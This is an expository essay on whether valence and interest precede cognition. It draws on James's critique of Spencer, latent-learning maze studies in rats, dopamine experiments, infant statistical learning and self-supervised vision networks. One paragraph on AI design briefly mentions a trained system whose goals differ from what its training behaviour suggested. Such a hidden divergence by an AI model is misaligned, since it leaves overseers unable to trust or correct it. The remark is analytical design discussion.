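# Whether Goals Come Before Cognition: Valence, Affect and the Origin of Goal-Directed Behaviour

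## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether affect or cognition comes first. Affect covers states such as pleasure, pain, moods and emotions. Cognition covers recognising, remembering, predicting and inferring. One tradition holds that affect comes first because what a creature finds pleasant, painful or interesting determines what it notices and learns about its surroundings. On this view, something like a goal is at work before the creature represents anything. The rival tradition holds that cognition comes first because a creature must recognise a thing before it can like or fear it. Its supporters also argue that many emotions presuppose a goal, as relief at catching a train presupposes wanting to catch it.

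### Two rats in one maze

A Y-shaped maze has food at the end of its left arm and water at the end of its right. A hungry rat and a thirsty rat each run it for a week, and the experimenter makes sure that both animals visit both arms equally often. The rats have seen the same maze, but they may not have learned the same things about it. Perhaps hunger only affects how a rat uses what it has learned. In that case the hungry rat also knows where the water is, and it will turn right as soon as it is thirsty instead of hungry. Or perhaps hunger affects what a rat learns, and the hungry rat learns little about where the water is because it doesn't need any.

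Psychologists ran many experiments of this kind in the middle of the twentieth century to study latent learning, which is learning that shows in behaviour only once the animal has a reason to use it. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (Jensen, 1957) reviewed this literature using a list of four experimental designs from Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review. Rats that had explored an empty maze usually made fewer errors when food was later placed in it. Jensen called the results highly contradictory for designs that changed whether an animal was hungry or thirsty between training and test.

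Later work weakened the view that a hungry rat learns nothing about water. In *Learning about water by hungry rats*, Capaldi, Hovancik and Davidson (1979) trained hungry rats to run down a straight alley. One group found food on every trial, a second found food on some trials and nothing on the rest, and a third found food on some trials and water on the rest. When water became the only reward, the group that had already found water there ran fastest. In another experiment, rats used to alternating food and water ran less well for a while after the water stopped, which suggests they had learned something about it. Capaldi and colleagues concluded that hungry rats can learn about water, at least when they are very hungry and also get food in the same place.

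The comparison is also complicated because withholding water changes a rat's interest in food. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, pointed out that animals without water eat less than usual and that hungry animals drink little. It is therefore hard to produce a rat that wants only water.

### Valence, interest and representation

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state or signal, which inclines a creature towards or away from something. It need not be conscious. Affect is the general term for states that have valence. Many psychologists use the word only for states that are felt, but the wider sense is more useful for studying rats and simpler animals, which cannot tell us whether they feel anything.

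Interest is whatever makes an item hold a particular creature's attention, apart from how often or how strongly the item is presented. A faint postmark draws a stamp collector's attention through interest, whereas a loud bang draws almost anyone's because it is loud. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* describes an experiment that separates interest from the frequency and strength of a stimulus. Mice heard one of two tones in random order, one signalling food at one port and the other water at a second port, and had five seconds to poke their noses into the right one. Once the mice had mastered this, the experimenters restricted either food or water overnight and tested them again. The tones are the same on hungry and thirsty days, so any difference in how a mouse responds to them has to come from its need.

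A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be wrong about it, as a map is wrong when it shows a bridge where there is none. A tree's rings vary with its age, but they are not a representation in this sense, because the tree cannot be mistaken about how old it is. It is harder than it looks to tell whether a rat in a maze has anything like a map. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, wrote that rats build "cognitive maps" of their mazes, and most readers since have taken him to mean representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading projects later psychology onto Tolman and badly distorts the text. That argument leaves open what rats have in their heads, but it is a reason not to treat the word "map" as settling the question.

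Cognition is the forming and using of representations, and it need not be conscious. Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt (2006), in *Semantic Processing Precedes Affect Retrieval*, describe how the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, responds to a given object with the same pattern of activity whatever its size, angle or lighting. Their example is the Sears Tower, seen from the street or from an aeroplane. On their account, this identification mostly happens without awareness, and the same cells respond the same way whether the object is good or bad. If this account is right, the brain contains representations that have no valence of their own and acquire it later in processing.

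### Behaving as if there were a goal, and having one

A thermostat's behaviour is goal-like because it brings a room to twenty degrees whether the room starts cold or warm. On a generous reading, the metal strip inside even represents the room's temperature, since a candle held underneath would make it register the wrong one. The strip turns on the heat by bending until it closes a contact, but nothing in the thermostat represents a warm room as an outcome of switching on the boiler.

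A bacterium swimming towards sugar moves in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, which is enough to carry it towards higher concentrations from almost any starting point. The sugar has positive valence for the bacterium in the thin sense of the definition, because it inclines the cell to approach. The mechanism compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago, and does not represent where the sugar is.

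A represented goal is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about because it represents it. Somebody planning a trip to Lisbon has such a goal. If she hears that the friend she meant to visit has moved to Porto, she buys a different ticket at once, without first having to arrive in Lisbon, be disappointed, and gradually lose the habit of going there. A bacterium does nothing comparable. With rats the answer depends on the experiment, and researchers have devised ingenious ways to find out which of their actions resemble the traveller's and which resemble a habit.

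An animal can have a bodily need without yet having a goal of either sort. *The Acquisition of an Appetite*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, reports that rats of weaning age do not look for water when they are dehydrated, although their bodies have been sensitive to dehydration since soon after birth. They learn to seek water by experiencing it while dehydrated, and one such experience can be enough. This complicates the simple view that needs supply ready-made goals and animals then use cognition to work out how to reach them.

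### Four claims

The idea that goals come before cognition runs together at least four claims.

- The timing claim: within a single encounter, affective evaluation occurs before recognition.
- The origin claim: valence appeared before representation in evolution, and needs less of the brain.
- The selection claim, which comes from the American psychologist William James: valence and interest decide which relations in the environment a creature attends to and learns.
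- The dependence claim: nothing counts as a representation except relative to some goal or need.

The four claims call for different kinds of evidence. Testing the timing claim requires laboratory measurements in milliseconds, while testing the origin claim requires comparing species and studying damaged brains. Learning experiments bear on the selection claim. The dependence claim is mostly philosophical, and timing measurements will not refute it.

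The timing claim can be false even if the origin claim is true, because an ability that evolved early can still operate late in a modern brain's processing. Storbeck and colleagues argue that the visual system has to identify an object before the brain can evaluate it. If so, the timing claim is false for human vision, but the origin claim may still be true, because bacteria were approaching sugar and avoiding poisons long before anything had a visual cortex.

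Storbeck and colleagues distinguish two ways one process can be prior to another. Identification is causally prior if evaluation needs its output. Evaluation is temporally prior if the two processes run independently and evaluation usually finishes sooner. Robert Zajonc, the best-known defender of affect first, argued that evaluation is temporally prior, while his opponent Richard Lazarus held that cognition is causally prior. A difference in speed would therefore not show that affect causes recognition. But if evaluation needs the output of identification, it cannot come first.

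The selection claim can hold even in cases that the timing claim does not help explain. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the paper mills of Academe*, recalled an experiment in which thirsty rats licked a spout and encountered a sweet taste or a clicking light. Rats that got a shock learned to avoid the bright, noisy water, while rats that fell ill learned to avoid the sweet water. The harm came after the drinking, so the rats had already sensed the cues, yet the kind of harm determined which cue they learned to avoid. Because shock and illness are both bad, a plus or minus sign alone could not have produced this difference. If valence selects, the kind of harm has to matter as well as its sign.

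Dependence can also hold where selection fails. If a creature recorded every regularity around it with equal care, its needs would have no influence on what it learned. A defender of the dependence claim could still argue that the creature's records are about food or about predators only because it has to eat and stay alive.

### A strong and a weak form of selection

The selection claim is the easiest of the four to overstate. In its strong form, a creature without valence learns nothing. The weak form is that such a creature would still learn a good deal, and that valence only biases learning, so that a creature pays more attention to what matters to it or learns it faster.

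One experiment seems to count against the strong form. Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, ran rats in a Y-maze of the kind described above, with food on the left and water on the right, but let them eat and drink their fill before every session. After seven days they made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first test run the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty rats did the opposite, so they had learned where the food and water were at a time when they wanted neither.

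Defenders of the strong form can reply that the experimenters put the rat into a cage with other rats after each run, and company is a mild reward. Perhaps that was all the valence the learning required. But the reward was the same whichever arm the rat had entered, so it cannot explain why the rats learned which arm held which dish. At most it kept them running and alert. Anyone who defends the strong form this way has given up the idea that valence picks out the particular relations a creature learns, and claims only that learning requires some valence to be present.

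Other results show that valence steers learning, but not whether learning requires it. For his doctoral dissertation, Hudson gave hungry rats a single shock as they ate from a cup mounted on a striped pattern. Most avoided the pattern afterwards, even weeks later, and some piled sawdust over it. Hudson had noticed that the rats seemed to look around after the shock, so he rebuilt the apparatus to make the pattern and the cup drop out of sight when the shock came. Many of these rats showed no fear of the pattern the next day, and some avoided other features of the cage instead. It seems that the pain made the rats search for its cause and that they learned from whatever they found. Both forms of the selection claim predict this.

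The phrase "without valence" is also ambiguous, since it can mean not caring about one particular thing or not caring about anything. An experimenter can feed a rat until it no longer wants food, but cannot remove all valence from the animal. A full rat still minds cold, pain and loneliness, and may be curious. Experiments on animals can therefore test whether learning about a thing requires caring about that thing. Whether a learner that cared about nothing could learn is a different question, which is more natural to study in artificial learners.

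### Reward and prediction in machines

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and seeing how well it did. Reward is a number that measures, for the learning algorithm, how good the latest result was. In a simulated version of the maze, the designer might award one point for reaching the food and nothing otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as turning left at the fork. Its value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. The fork yields no points, but it gains a high value because the food is close by. Many algorithms improve these estimates using the difference between the predicted reward and the actual reward, which neuroscientists have also looked for in the brain.

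The agent also needs a state representation, which is its way of dividing experience into situations it treats as the same or different. If it treats two forks in a maze as the same situation, it cannot learn to turn left at one and right at the other. As with the two rats, an agent that gets points for food and one that gets points for water may do best with different divisions of the same maze.

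Reward, like valence, sorts results into better and worse, but it is not the same as a goal. An agent may learn to reach food from every corner of a maze with a policy that specifies only which turns to make. This behaviour is goal-like, but the agent has a represented goal only if some internal state stands for the food as an outcome and the agent's choice of turns depends on that state.

In self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict missing or later parts of its data, such as the next word in a text, and gets no reward for acting. Large language models go through a long stage of this before any training with reward. This looks like learning without valence. A defender of the strong form might answer that the network's prediction error is a sort of valence, since training pushes the network away from whatever raises it. But the error measures how accurate a guess is, so a wrong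 guess about a recipe and a wrong guess about a poison can produce exactly the same error. Hunger is very different, because it is tied to an animal's need for food.

Whether goals come before cognition affects how designers can give an AI system goals. If a system can learn about the world without caring about any of it, designers could in principle train it first and add a goal afterwards, written in concepts it already has. If the strong selection claim is right, they would have to build in some source of valence, something like hunger or curiosity, before the system could learn much. Training on prediction or reward may also produce goals that nobody wrote down, in which case designers would have to shape those goals and find out what they are. These approaches can be combined, but they fail in different ways. A designer can write the wrong goal, build a drive with unforeseen effects,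 or train a system whose goals differ from those its behaviour in training suggested.

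## William James's argument that interest decides what experience teaches

The selection claim comes from William James's long quarrel with Herbert Spencer, a British philosopher who used one principle of evolution to explain the solar system, living things and nations. James had loved Spencer's work as a young man. According to Lempert, in *Pragmatic Constructivism* (1997), he no longer admired it by the time he taught a Harvard course from Spencer's psychology textbook and encouraged the students to challenge it. James's lecture notes became his first important article, *Remarks on Spencer's definition of mind as correspondence* (1878).

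### Mind as adjustment

Spencer defined mind, like life, as a continuous adjustment of internal relations to external ones. An external relation is a connection between things in a creature's surroundings, such as thunder following lightning. The matching internal relation is a connection inside the creature, such as expecting thunder after a flash.

*Was James Psychologistic?* (Klein, 2016) describes the examples Spencer used to move from bodies to minds. A yeast cell floats in a uniform solution and only has to absorb nutrients as they reach its surface. Protozoa live where food is unevenly spread, so they swim. Land plants find nutrients in the soil but not in the air, so they have a kind of circulatory system. Some animals have to respond to things at a distance, and Spencer thought cognition evolved for this purpose.

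He explained the adjustment by repetition. The more often one thing follows another in experience, the more firmly the thought of the first calls up the thought of the second, other things being equal. By this law, a hungry rat and a thirsty rat that have visited both arms of a maze equally often should know both arms equally well.

James called the definition "vagueness incarnate" but considered it much more fertile than the older psychology, which had studied the soul as if it had no surroundings (quoted in Baiardi, 2012, *Intentionality, Fitness and Evolution in William James's Pragmatism*).

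### The reply of 1878

James objected mainly that correspondence alone cannot distinguish intelligent responses from other changes. Spencer used the polyp, a small, tentacled aquatic animal, as one of his simple cases. A polyp's body matches its surroundings in many ways that have nothing to do with intelligence. It warms when the water warms, as a pebble does. Only changes that help the polyp stay alive are worth calling adjustments. As Lempert recounts, James argued that Spencer had relied on the goal of survival without mentioning it.

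James therefore redefined right or intelligent mental action as setting up inner relations that correspond to outer ones and favour the thinker's survival, or at least its physical well-being. He classed survival among the "pure subjective interests on the animal's part". Survival concerns a future that may never happen, so it does not correspond to anything already in the animal's surroundings.

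A defender of Spencer can answer that natural selection supplies the standard. Polyps that reacted badly left fewer descendants, and a biologist can say so without assuming that the survivors had an interest in surviving. The polyp argument also has little bearing on learning, since a polyp could need to stay alive without that need affecting what it learned. The argument concerns what makes an inner change the right response to an outer one, so it is closer to the dependence claim than to the selection claim.

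James added that survival is only one of many human interests. People also care about friendship, play, art and religion, and he thought some of these make mere existence tolerable. If survival were the only measure of a good mind, Shakespeare, Beethoven and the study of starlight would be waste products, which James found implausible because "the slag-heap is too big". Spencer could call such thoughts failures of adjustment, but his law would then prescribe how people ought to think, and he had offered it as a description of how they do think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James* entry quotes James's verdict that Spencer "merely takes sides with the telos [purpose] he happens to prefer".

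The essay also contains the beginnings of a theory of learning. Baiardi reads James as holding that pleasant things attract a creature's attention and so develop more extensive connections in its brain, while the creature picks out unpleasant things in order to avoid them and quickly ignores everything else. In November 1878 James told his publisher, Henry Holt, that he did not mind Spencer emphasising the environment, but objected that Spencer ignored the interests that "co-operate with the environment in moulding intelligence". This is the weak form of the selection claim, since it accepts that the environment also shapes intelligence.

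### The dogs in the Vatican

Twelve years later, James put the point more strongly in *The Principles of Psychology*, writing that without selective interest, "experience is an utter chaos". He accused Spencer of treating the creature as passive clay and experience as rain that marks the clay most deeply where the most drops fall. His argument against this view has four steps.

1. Far more is present to a creature's senses than the creature ever learns.
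2. How often things are present does not explain which of them it learns.
3. Interest does explain this.
4. The interest is therefore not itself a product of the experience from which it selects.

James supported the second step with an imagined race of dogs that lived for generations in the Vatican, with marble statues constantly before their eyes. If repetition shaped minds, the dogs would eventually become connoisseurs of sculpture. James thought that an eternity among the statues would leave a dog as inartistic as before, "for the lack of an original interest to knit his discriminations on to". But the dogs would learn the smells at the bases of the pedestals far better than any line of museum attendants could.

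Even as a thought experiment, the example doesn't separate interest from sensory ability. Dogs see fine detail less well than people do and have a far better sense of smell, so their senses alone might explain why the dogs ignore the statues and the attendants miss the smells. A fair test would need creatures with the same senses and exposure but different interests.

The second step does not depend on the dogs, because a rare event can teach more than a common one. Hudson's rats avoided a striped pattern for weeks after a single shock. James had concluded that interest can give the least frequent associations more power over thought than the most frequent ones. This refutes the view that frequency alone decides what experience teaches, but frequency still matters a good deal. In the last chapter of the *Principles*, James says that experience moulds us every hour. He writes that we are sure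 that fire will burn, less sure that thunder will follow lightning, and not at all sure whether a strange dog will bark at us. In these cases our confidence depends on how regularly one event follows the other.

The step from the third point to the fourth also needs care, because people acquire interests. A stamp collector's interest, for example, may have begun when his grandmother gave him an album. James could reply that the boy paid attention to the album only because he already cared about his grandmother, and that this interest needs an explanation too. This chain of interests cannot go back for ever, so some interest must have existed before any learning. But the chain could also begin with something other than an interest. Loudness alone can draw a baby's attention, and repetition might teach the baby things it never cared about. James's reply works only if learning always needs an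 interest to start it, which a follower of Spencer denies.

### Where the interests come from

The picture of rain on clay is also unfair to Spencer, who denied that the newborn mind is a blank. If it were, he asked, why could a horse not learn as much as a man, and why do a cat and a dog raised in the same household not develop the same kind of intelligence? He explained the differences by describing the brain as a register of experiences going back through the whole evolution of life. Each generation passed on some of the connections that repetition had formed in it, and the most constant of these became innate. On this theory, a dog is born with an interest in smells because smells filled the lives of its ancestors, so the environment would still have produced the interest, but over many generations.

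James answers this in the chapter on attention. He grants that the origin of interest is "doubtless perfectly natural", but says that interest "makes experience more than it is made by it". Dogs get their interest in smells from their ancestors, but a particular dog already has that interest when it reaches its first pedestal, and the interest determines what it learns there.

James gives a longer answer in the last chapter, where he distinguishes two ways in which natural causes change a mind. When a bell rings, a person hears the ringing and also learns something about the bell. A dose of quinine can make her ears ring too, but she learns nothing about quinine from the ringing. James uses the word "experience" only for causes like the bell. Like quinine, a natural event in an egg cell may affect a mind without teaching it anything about the cause, as when it gives someone a gift for singing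 but no knowledge of embryology. James thought that the inborn structure of the mind arose in this second way, through accidental variations that later generations inherited. He saw no good evidence that instincts came from what our ancestors had learned.

Later biology supports James. If pups that happen to care about smells find more food and leave more offspring, selection can spread that interest without any dog passing on what it has learned. Spencer's theory requires animals to inherit their parents' learned associations, and biologists have not found a general mechanism for this. The environment still matters a great deal in the Darwinian account, because it affects which variations last. A follower of Spencer can therefore still say that interests suit the world because the world shaped them, but has to give up the idea that it did so through repetition.

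### Experiments with equal exposure

The *Principles* offers no measurements to support the story of the dogs. Researchers have since run the kind of experiment needed to test it, in which learners encounter the same things equally often and only the importance of those things differs.

Polley, Steinberg and Merzenich (2006), in *Perceptual learning directs auditory cortical map reorganization through top-down influences*, trained two groups of rats on the same set of sounds, which varied in pitch and loudness. One group had to attend to pitch and the other to loudness. The researchers then recorded from the auditory cortex, where cells are arranged by the pitch they respond to best. In the rats that had attended to pitch, the area for the target pitches had grown, but the coding of loudness had not changed. In the other group, more cells had become tuned to the target loudness, but the pitch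 map had not changed. Spencer's law of repetition does not explain the difference, because both groups had heard the same sounds.

An earlier experiment changed the same map without a task. Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001), in *Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, played rats a tone while stimulating the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region whose dopamine cells respond to novelty and unexpected reward. The area of auditory cortex for that tone expanded, and the areas for neighbouring pitches shrank. When Bao, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2003), in *Suppression of cortical representation through backward conditioning*, played the tone after the stimulation instead, the area for the tone shrank. How often the rats heard the tone cannot by itself explain why its area grew in one case and shrank in the other. But the stimulation may not have given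 the rats an interest in the tone, since it might have acted as a teaching signal without making them care about anything.

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, had volunteers search displays of coloured circles for a red or a green one. Finding one of these colours usually earned five cents, and finding the other usually earned one cent. In a second stage, the payments stopped and the volunteers looked for an odd shape, such as a diamond among circles, so colour no longer mattered. They were slower when one of the other shapes had the colour that had usually earned five cents, though only by about 16 milliseconds on responses that took around two-thirds of a second. Anderson and Yantis (2013), in *Persistence of value-driven attentional capture*, still found an effect more than six months after training.

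Payment may not fully explain this result, because the volunteers had spent the first stage looking for red and green and might have gone on noticing those colours out of habit. Sha and Jiang (2016), in *Components of reward-driven attentional capture*, ran a version without payment and found that former target colours still slowed people down. Adding payment did not significantly increase the slowing. Le Pelley, Pearson, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *When goals conflict with values*, avoided this problem by using colours that were never targets. The colour of a distracting shape showed whether a large or a small reward was on offer, and anyone who looked at the shape lost the reward. People still looked more often at the colour that went with large rewards. Rusz, Le Pelley, Kompier and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-driven distraction*, pooled about ninety results and found a reliable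 but fairly small effect of reward. Both value and a history of searching for something therefore seem to draw attention.

These studies measure attention, but James's claim is about what a creature learns. Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) tested memory in *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit*. Volunteers rated their curiosity about trivia questions they could not answer. Later they saw each question again and, while waiting several seconds for the answer, a photograph of a stranger's face. In a surprise test they recalled about 71 per cent of the answers they had been curious about and 54 per cent of the others. Prior knowledge may explain some of this difference, because it helps memory and people tend to be curious about subjects they already know something about. The faces are a better test because they had nothing to do with the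 questions. Volunteers recognised about 42 per cent of the faces they had seen while curious and 38 per cent of the rest.

The result for faces only partly supports James. He thought that interest picks out particular items and leaves the rest in the background, but these volunteers were curious about an answer and remembered an irrelevant face slightly better. Curiosity seems to have improved memory for whatever was present. In *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory for incidental information*, Murphy, Dehmelt, Yonelinas and colleagues (2021) found the benefit again in two experiments, but only for faces that appeared soon after the question. Such a brief, general boost could help a creature learn about the surroundings of something interesting, but it would not by itself explain why dogs learn smells and ignore statues.

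All these experiments support the weak form of the selection claim. They compare more interest with less, or a rewarded item with a less rewarded one, and none of them includes a learner that cares about nothing. Learning was well above zero even in the conditions with less interest or reward. Gruber's volunteers, for example, remembered more than half of the answers they had not been curious about. Rats that learn an empty maze and networks that learn only to predict text are further evidence that learning does not need a reward for each thing learned.

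Repetition can change even the auditory cortex without any training. In *Persistent and specific influences of early acoustic environments on primary auditory cortex*, Zhang, Bao and Merzenich (2001) raised rat pups in a room with pulses of a single tone. Nothing the pups wanted depended on the tone, yet the area of cortex that responds to it grew, and the change lasted into adulthood. Passive exposure changes the auditory cortex much less in adult rats. At least in this part of the brain, Spencer's account fits young animals better than adult ones.

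## Learning that happens without reward

If a repeated tone can reshape a rat pup's hearing when nothing the pup wants depends on it, learning may not require interest. Psychologists first argued about this over hungry adult rats in mazes. The dominant theory was Edward Thorndike's law of effect, under which satisfaction after a response strengthens the response's connection to the situation, and discomfort weakens it. On this theory, a hungry rat that finds no food at the end of a maze should not learn the way there.

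### Hungry rats in an empty maze

Hugh Blodgett, a student of Tolman's at Berkeley, tested this in 1929 in a maze with six choice points. Some of his rats found food in the end box from the first day, while others found the box empty until the seventh. In a review of this literature, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, Croake (1973) reports that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Blodgett then put food in the box, and almost immediately these rats made as few errors as the first group.

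Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with fourteen choice points and one run a day for seventeen days. One group found food every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found any and improved only a little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day. In Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the experiment's data, this group did as well on day twelve as the rats fed every day.

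The rats in the third group first found food in the end box on day eleven, so it could not have influenced their runs until day twelve. The group fed daily took many days to learn the fourteen turns, so a single meal could not have taught them to the third group. Those rats must have learned much of the layout earlier, while their error count hardly changed. According to Ormrod (2008), Tolman concluded that reward affects performance, not learning. An error count records where a rat goes, and a rat with no reason to hurry to an empty box may look into a blind alley even if it knows the alley is blind.

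Reynolds failed to repeat Blodgett's result in 1945, and so did Meehl and MacCorquodale in 1949. Croake suggests that they failed because they used dry food where Blodgett had used wet mash, and because Reynolds's rats had already run other mazes. Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, but Croake also lists six studies of this design with positive results, including Blodgett's.

### Whether the maze was ever free of reward

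Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, had built a theory in which a habit grows when a response reduces a drive such as hunger. The latent-learning results led him to add a term for incentive, the value of the outcome to the animal. UTEP's *Kenneth Spence*, a page of course notes, gives the later formula as

reaction potential = D × H × K − I

where D is drive, H is habit strength, K is incentive and I is inhibition. Suppose that D is 1, that inhibition is negligible, and that a rat has a habit of 0.5 for the correct turn and 0.4 for the wrong one. In an empty maze K might be 0.1, and the correct turn is then ahead by only 0.01. If food raises K to 1, the lead becomes 0.1 overnight, although neither habit has changed.

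This explains the sudden fall in errors only if the correct turn already had the stronger habit. In Hull's theory a habit needs reinforcement, so the rats must have had some reward before the food was introduced. Drive theorists found several possible rewards, including escape from a blind alley and escape from the maze itself, since the experimenter lifted each rat out of the end box after its run. MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze without food or water, and after two days the rats already tended to avoid the blind alleys. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that escape from the blind alleys had rewarded the correct path.

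Buxton had addressed the first of these candidates in 1940. He let rats explore a twelve-unit maze for three nights, putting them in and taking them out at various points so that leaving the maze was not tied to the end box. He then made them hungry, gave them a few bites of food in the end box and moved them to the start. Croake reports that these rats found their way back to the food better than rats with no experience of the maze.

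In an experiment that Seward published in 1949, rats explored a T-shaped maze with a different box at the end of each arm. Seward then placed each rat directly in one of the boxes, where it found food for the first time, and returned it to the start. Most rats chose the arm that led to that box, while rats that had not explored the maze chose at random. Escape from blind alleys does not explain this result. Any small reward for exploring was the same in both arms, so it cannot explain how the rats knew which arm led to which box. The same is true of the company that Spence and Lippitt's rats had after each run.

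Explaining learning by a hidden reward can also be circular. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, pointed out this risk in Thorndike's definition of a satisfying state. If the only evidence that a rat enjoys leaving a maze is that it learned the maze, then the enjoyment doesn't explain the learning. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, proposed avoiding the problem by identifying a reward in one situation and using it to predict learning in another. By this standard, a theorist who thinks that being lifted out of the maze rewards a rat should show that the rat will also learn to press a lever to be lifted out.

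Hull's ally Kenneth Spence eventually gave up the requirement that learning be rewarded. In his later theory, habits grow each time an animal makes a response, with or without reward, and reward acts through incentive. A theory of habits can therefore account for latent learning without assuming that the rat has a cognitive map. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and criticised the common statements that behavioural theories cannot explain these results and that the results prove reinforcement unnecessary. He is right that they don't prove this, because nobody can rule out every small reward. But Spence's theory is still incompatible with the strong form of the selection claim, since it implies that an animal can learn things that have brought it no reward.

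### Linking two things before either matters

Sensory preconditioning is a cleaner test because the animal has nothing to explore or find. The experimenter first presents two neutral cues together, such as a tone followed by a light, and the animal's behaviour does not change. Next, the experimenter pairs the light alone with food or a shock. Finally, the experimenter plays the tone alone. If the animal now looks for food or freezes in fear, it must have linked the tone with the light while both were still neutral, because the tone has never accompanied the food or the shock. W. J. Brogden demonstrated the effect in dogs in 1939, and many laboratories have since repeated it in other species.

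Learning without reward may still depend on the brain's reward system. Many neuroscientists treat the burst of midbrain dopamine that follows an unexpected reward as the signal that teaches an animal the value of a cue. Sharpe and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, tested whether the burst also matters for learning about neutral cues. They taught rats that one cue predicts a second, then presented the first cue together with a new one, followed by the second. Rats normally learn little about the new cue because they already expect the second. When the researchers used light to make dopamine cells fire as the second cue began, the rats learned to link the new cue to it. Suppressing the cells during ordinary pairings of neutral cues weakened learning.

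Experiments with drugs gave similar but less consistent results. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) found that blocking either D1 or D2 receptors before the neutral pairings reduced what rats learned from them. A less selective drug that blocks both had no effect, which is hard to explain if this learning simply depends on both receptors.

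Two further studies count against the idea that rats give neutral cues a little value, which a supporter of the selection claim might infer from dopamine's role in neutral learning. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats worked to hear a cue that had come directly before food, but not one linked to food only through another cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes the same test with a cue that rats had learned about with the help of artificial dopamine bursts. The rats went to the food cup when they heard this cue, but would not work to hear it.

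The second study also used the fact that, in sensory preconditioning, rats respond more strongly to the first cue after a dozen pairings than after 48, as if they had overlearned the sequence. If dopamine bursts added value, a rat that received many of them during the pairings should respond more. If the bursts only helped the rat learn the link faster, it should reach the overlearned stage sooner and respond less. The rats responded less, so it seems dopamine can help an animal learn that one thing follows another without making either attractive.

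### Syllables and wallpaper

Babies also learn regularities that bring them no reward. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played babies two minutes of synthetic speech made of four invented words, such as "bidaku", in random order and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of the three other words could follow, each with a probability of about one third. These probabilities were the only clue to where the words began and ended. Afterwards the babies listened nearly a second longer to sequences that crossed word boundaries than to the words, which suggests that they could tell the two apart and found the words familiar.

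The words had also occurred more often than the other sequences, so the babies might just have kept count. The same team removed this difference in a 1998 follow-up, and the babies still distinguished the words from the other sequences. Spencer's law of repetition is therefore too crude even here, because learning depended on how reliably one syllable predicted the next as well as on how often they occurred together. James's alternative does not help much either, because the babies had no obvious reason to care about "bidaku", and Teinonen and colleagues found signs of similar learning in sleeping newborns (*Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials*, 2009).

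The closest real counterpart to James's dogs in the Vatican is an experiment with mice. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) had mice run on a floating ball through virtual corridors, whose walls were textured with pieces of photographs of things like leaves and circles. Some of the mice were thirsty and got water in one of two corridors. Others had unlimited water at home and got none in the corridors, so the walls had nothing to do with reward for them. The researchers recorded from up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex.

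In both the rewarded and unrewarded mice, many more neurons in one part of the visual cortex came to respond differently to the two textures. This did not happen in mice that had run past plain gratings. Both groups then saw a second pattern from the same leaf photograph. Their brains at first responded similarly to the two leaf patterns, but came to respond differently with experience, even in the mice for which neither pattern had ever predicted water. The clearest difference between the groups was further forward in the visual cortex, where only the rewarded mice showed a signal that built up in anticipation of water.

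Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the unrewarded learning helped mice with a later task. They let eleven new mice run past textures for ten days without reward, showed seven others only gratings, and gave five no such experience. All the mice then had to lick for water in one of two textured corridors. Only the mice that had already seen the textures began to distinguish the corridors on the first day of active training. By the fifth day all three groups did well, so the earlier exposure sped up learning but was not essential.

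These mice learned more from their walls than James expected his dogs to learn from the Vatican statues. But the dogs could ignore the statues and smell the pedestals, while the experimenters had fixed the mice's heads in place and surrounded them with screens. The experiment shows that a mouse can learn a texture it has no use for, but not what it would have learned if something more interesting had been in the room. Interest does matter when there is a choice, as it did for the rats trained on either the pitch or the loudness of the same sounds.

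### Vision networks with no appetite

Learning without reward can also be studied in a vision network, which, unlike the dogs, has no hunger, boredom or sense of smell. Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained a network called DINO on more than a million photographs without labels for what they showed. The training program makes several differently cropped and recoloured versions of each photograph and adjusts the network so that its outputs for these versions match.

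The researchers tested what DINO had learned by showing it new photographs and finding the labelled photographs that produced the most similar outputs. Those labels gave the right category, out of a thousand, about 78 per cent of the time. The network had already grouped similar things together, so the labels supplied only the names. Its successor, DINOv2, makes finer distinctions. A simple classifier trained on its outputs identifies the correct breed in more than 95 per cent of photographs in a standard collection of 37 cat and dog breeds.

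A network trained on pictures of the Vatican would presumably learn to make fine visual distinctions in the marble without any interest in it. James was therefore wrong if he meant that no learner could do this, though he may have been right about dogs. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* compares many networks with recordings from mice and finds that the most accurate model learned by a self-supervised method. How well a network sorted photographs into categories did not predict how closely it resembled a mouse's visual cortex.

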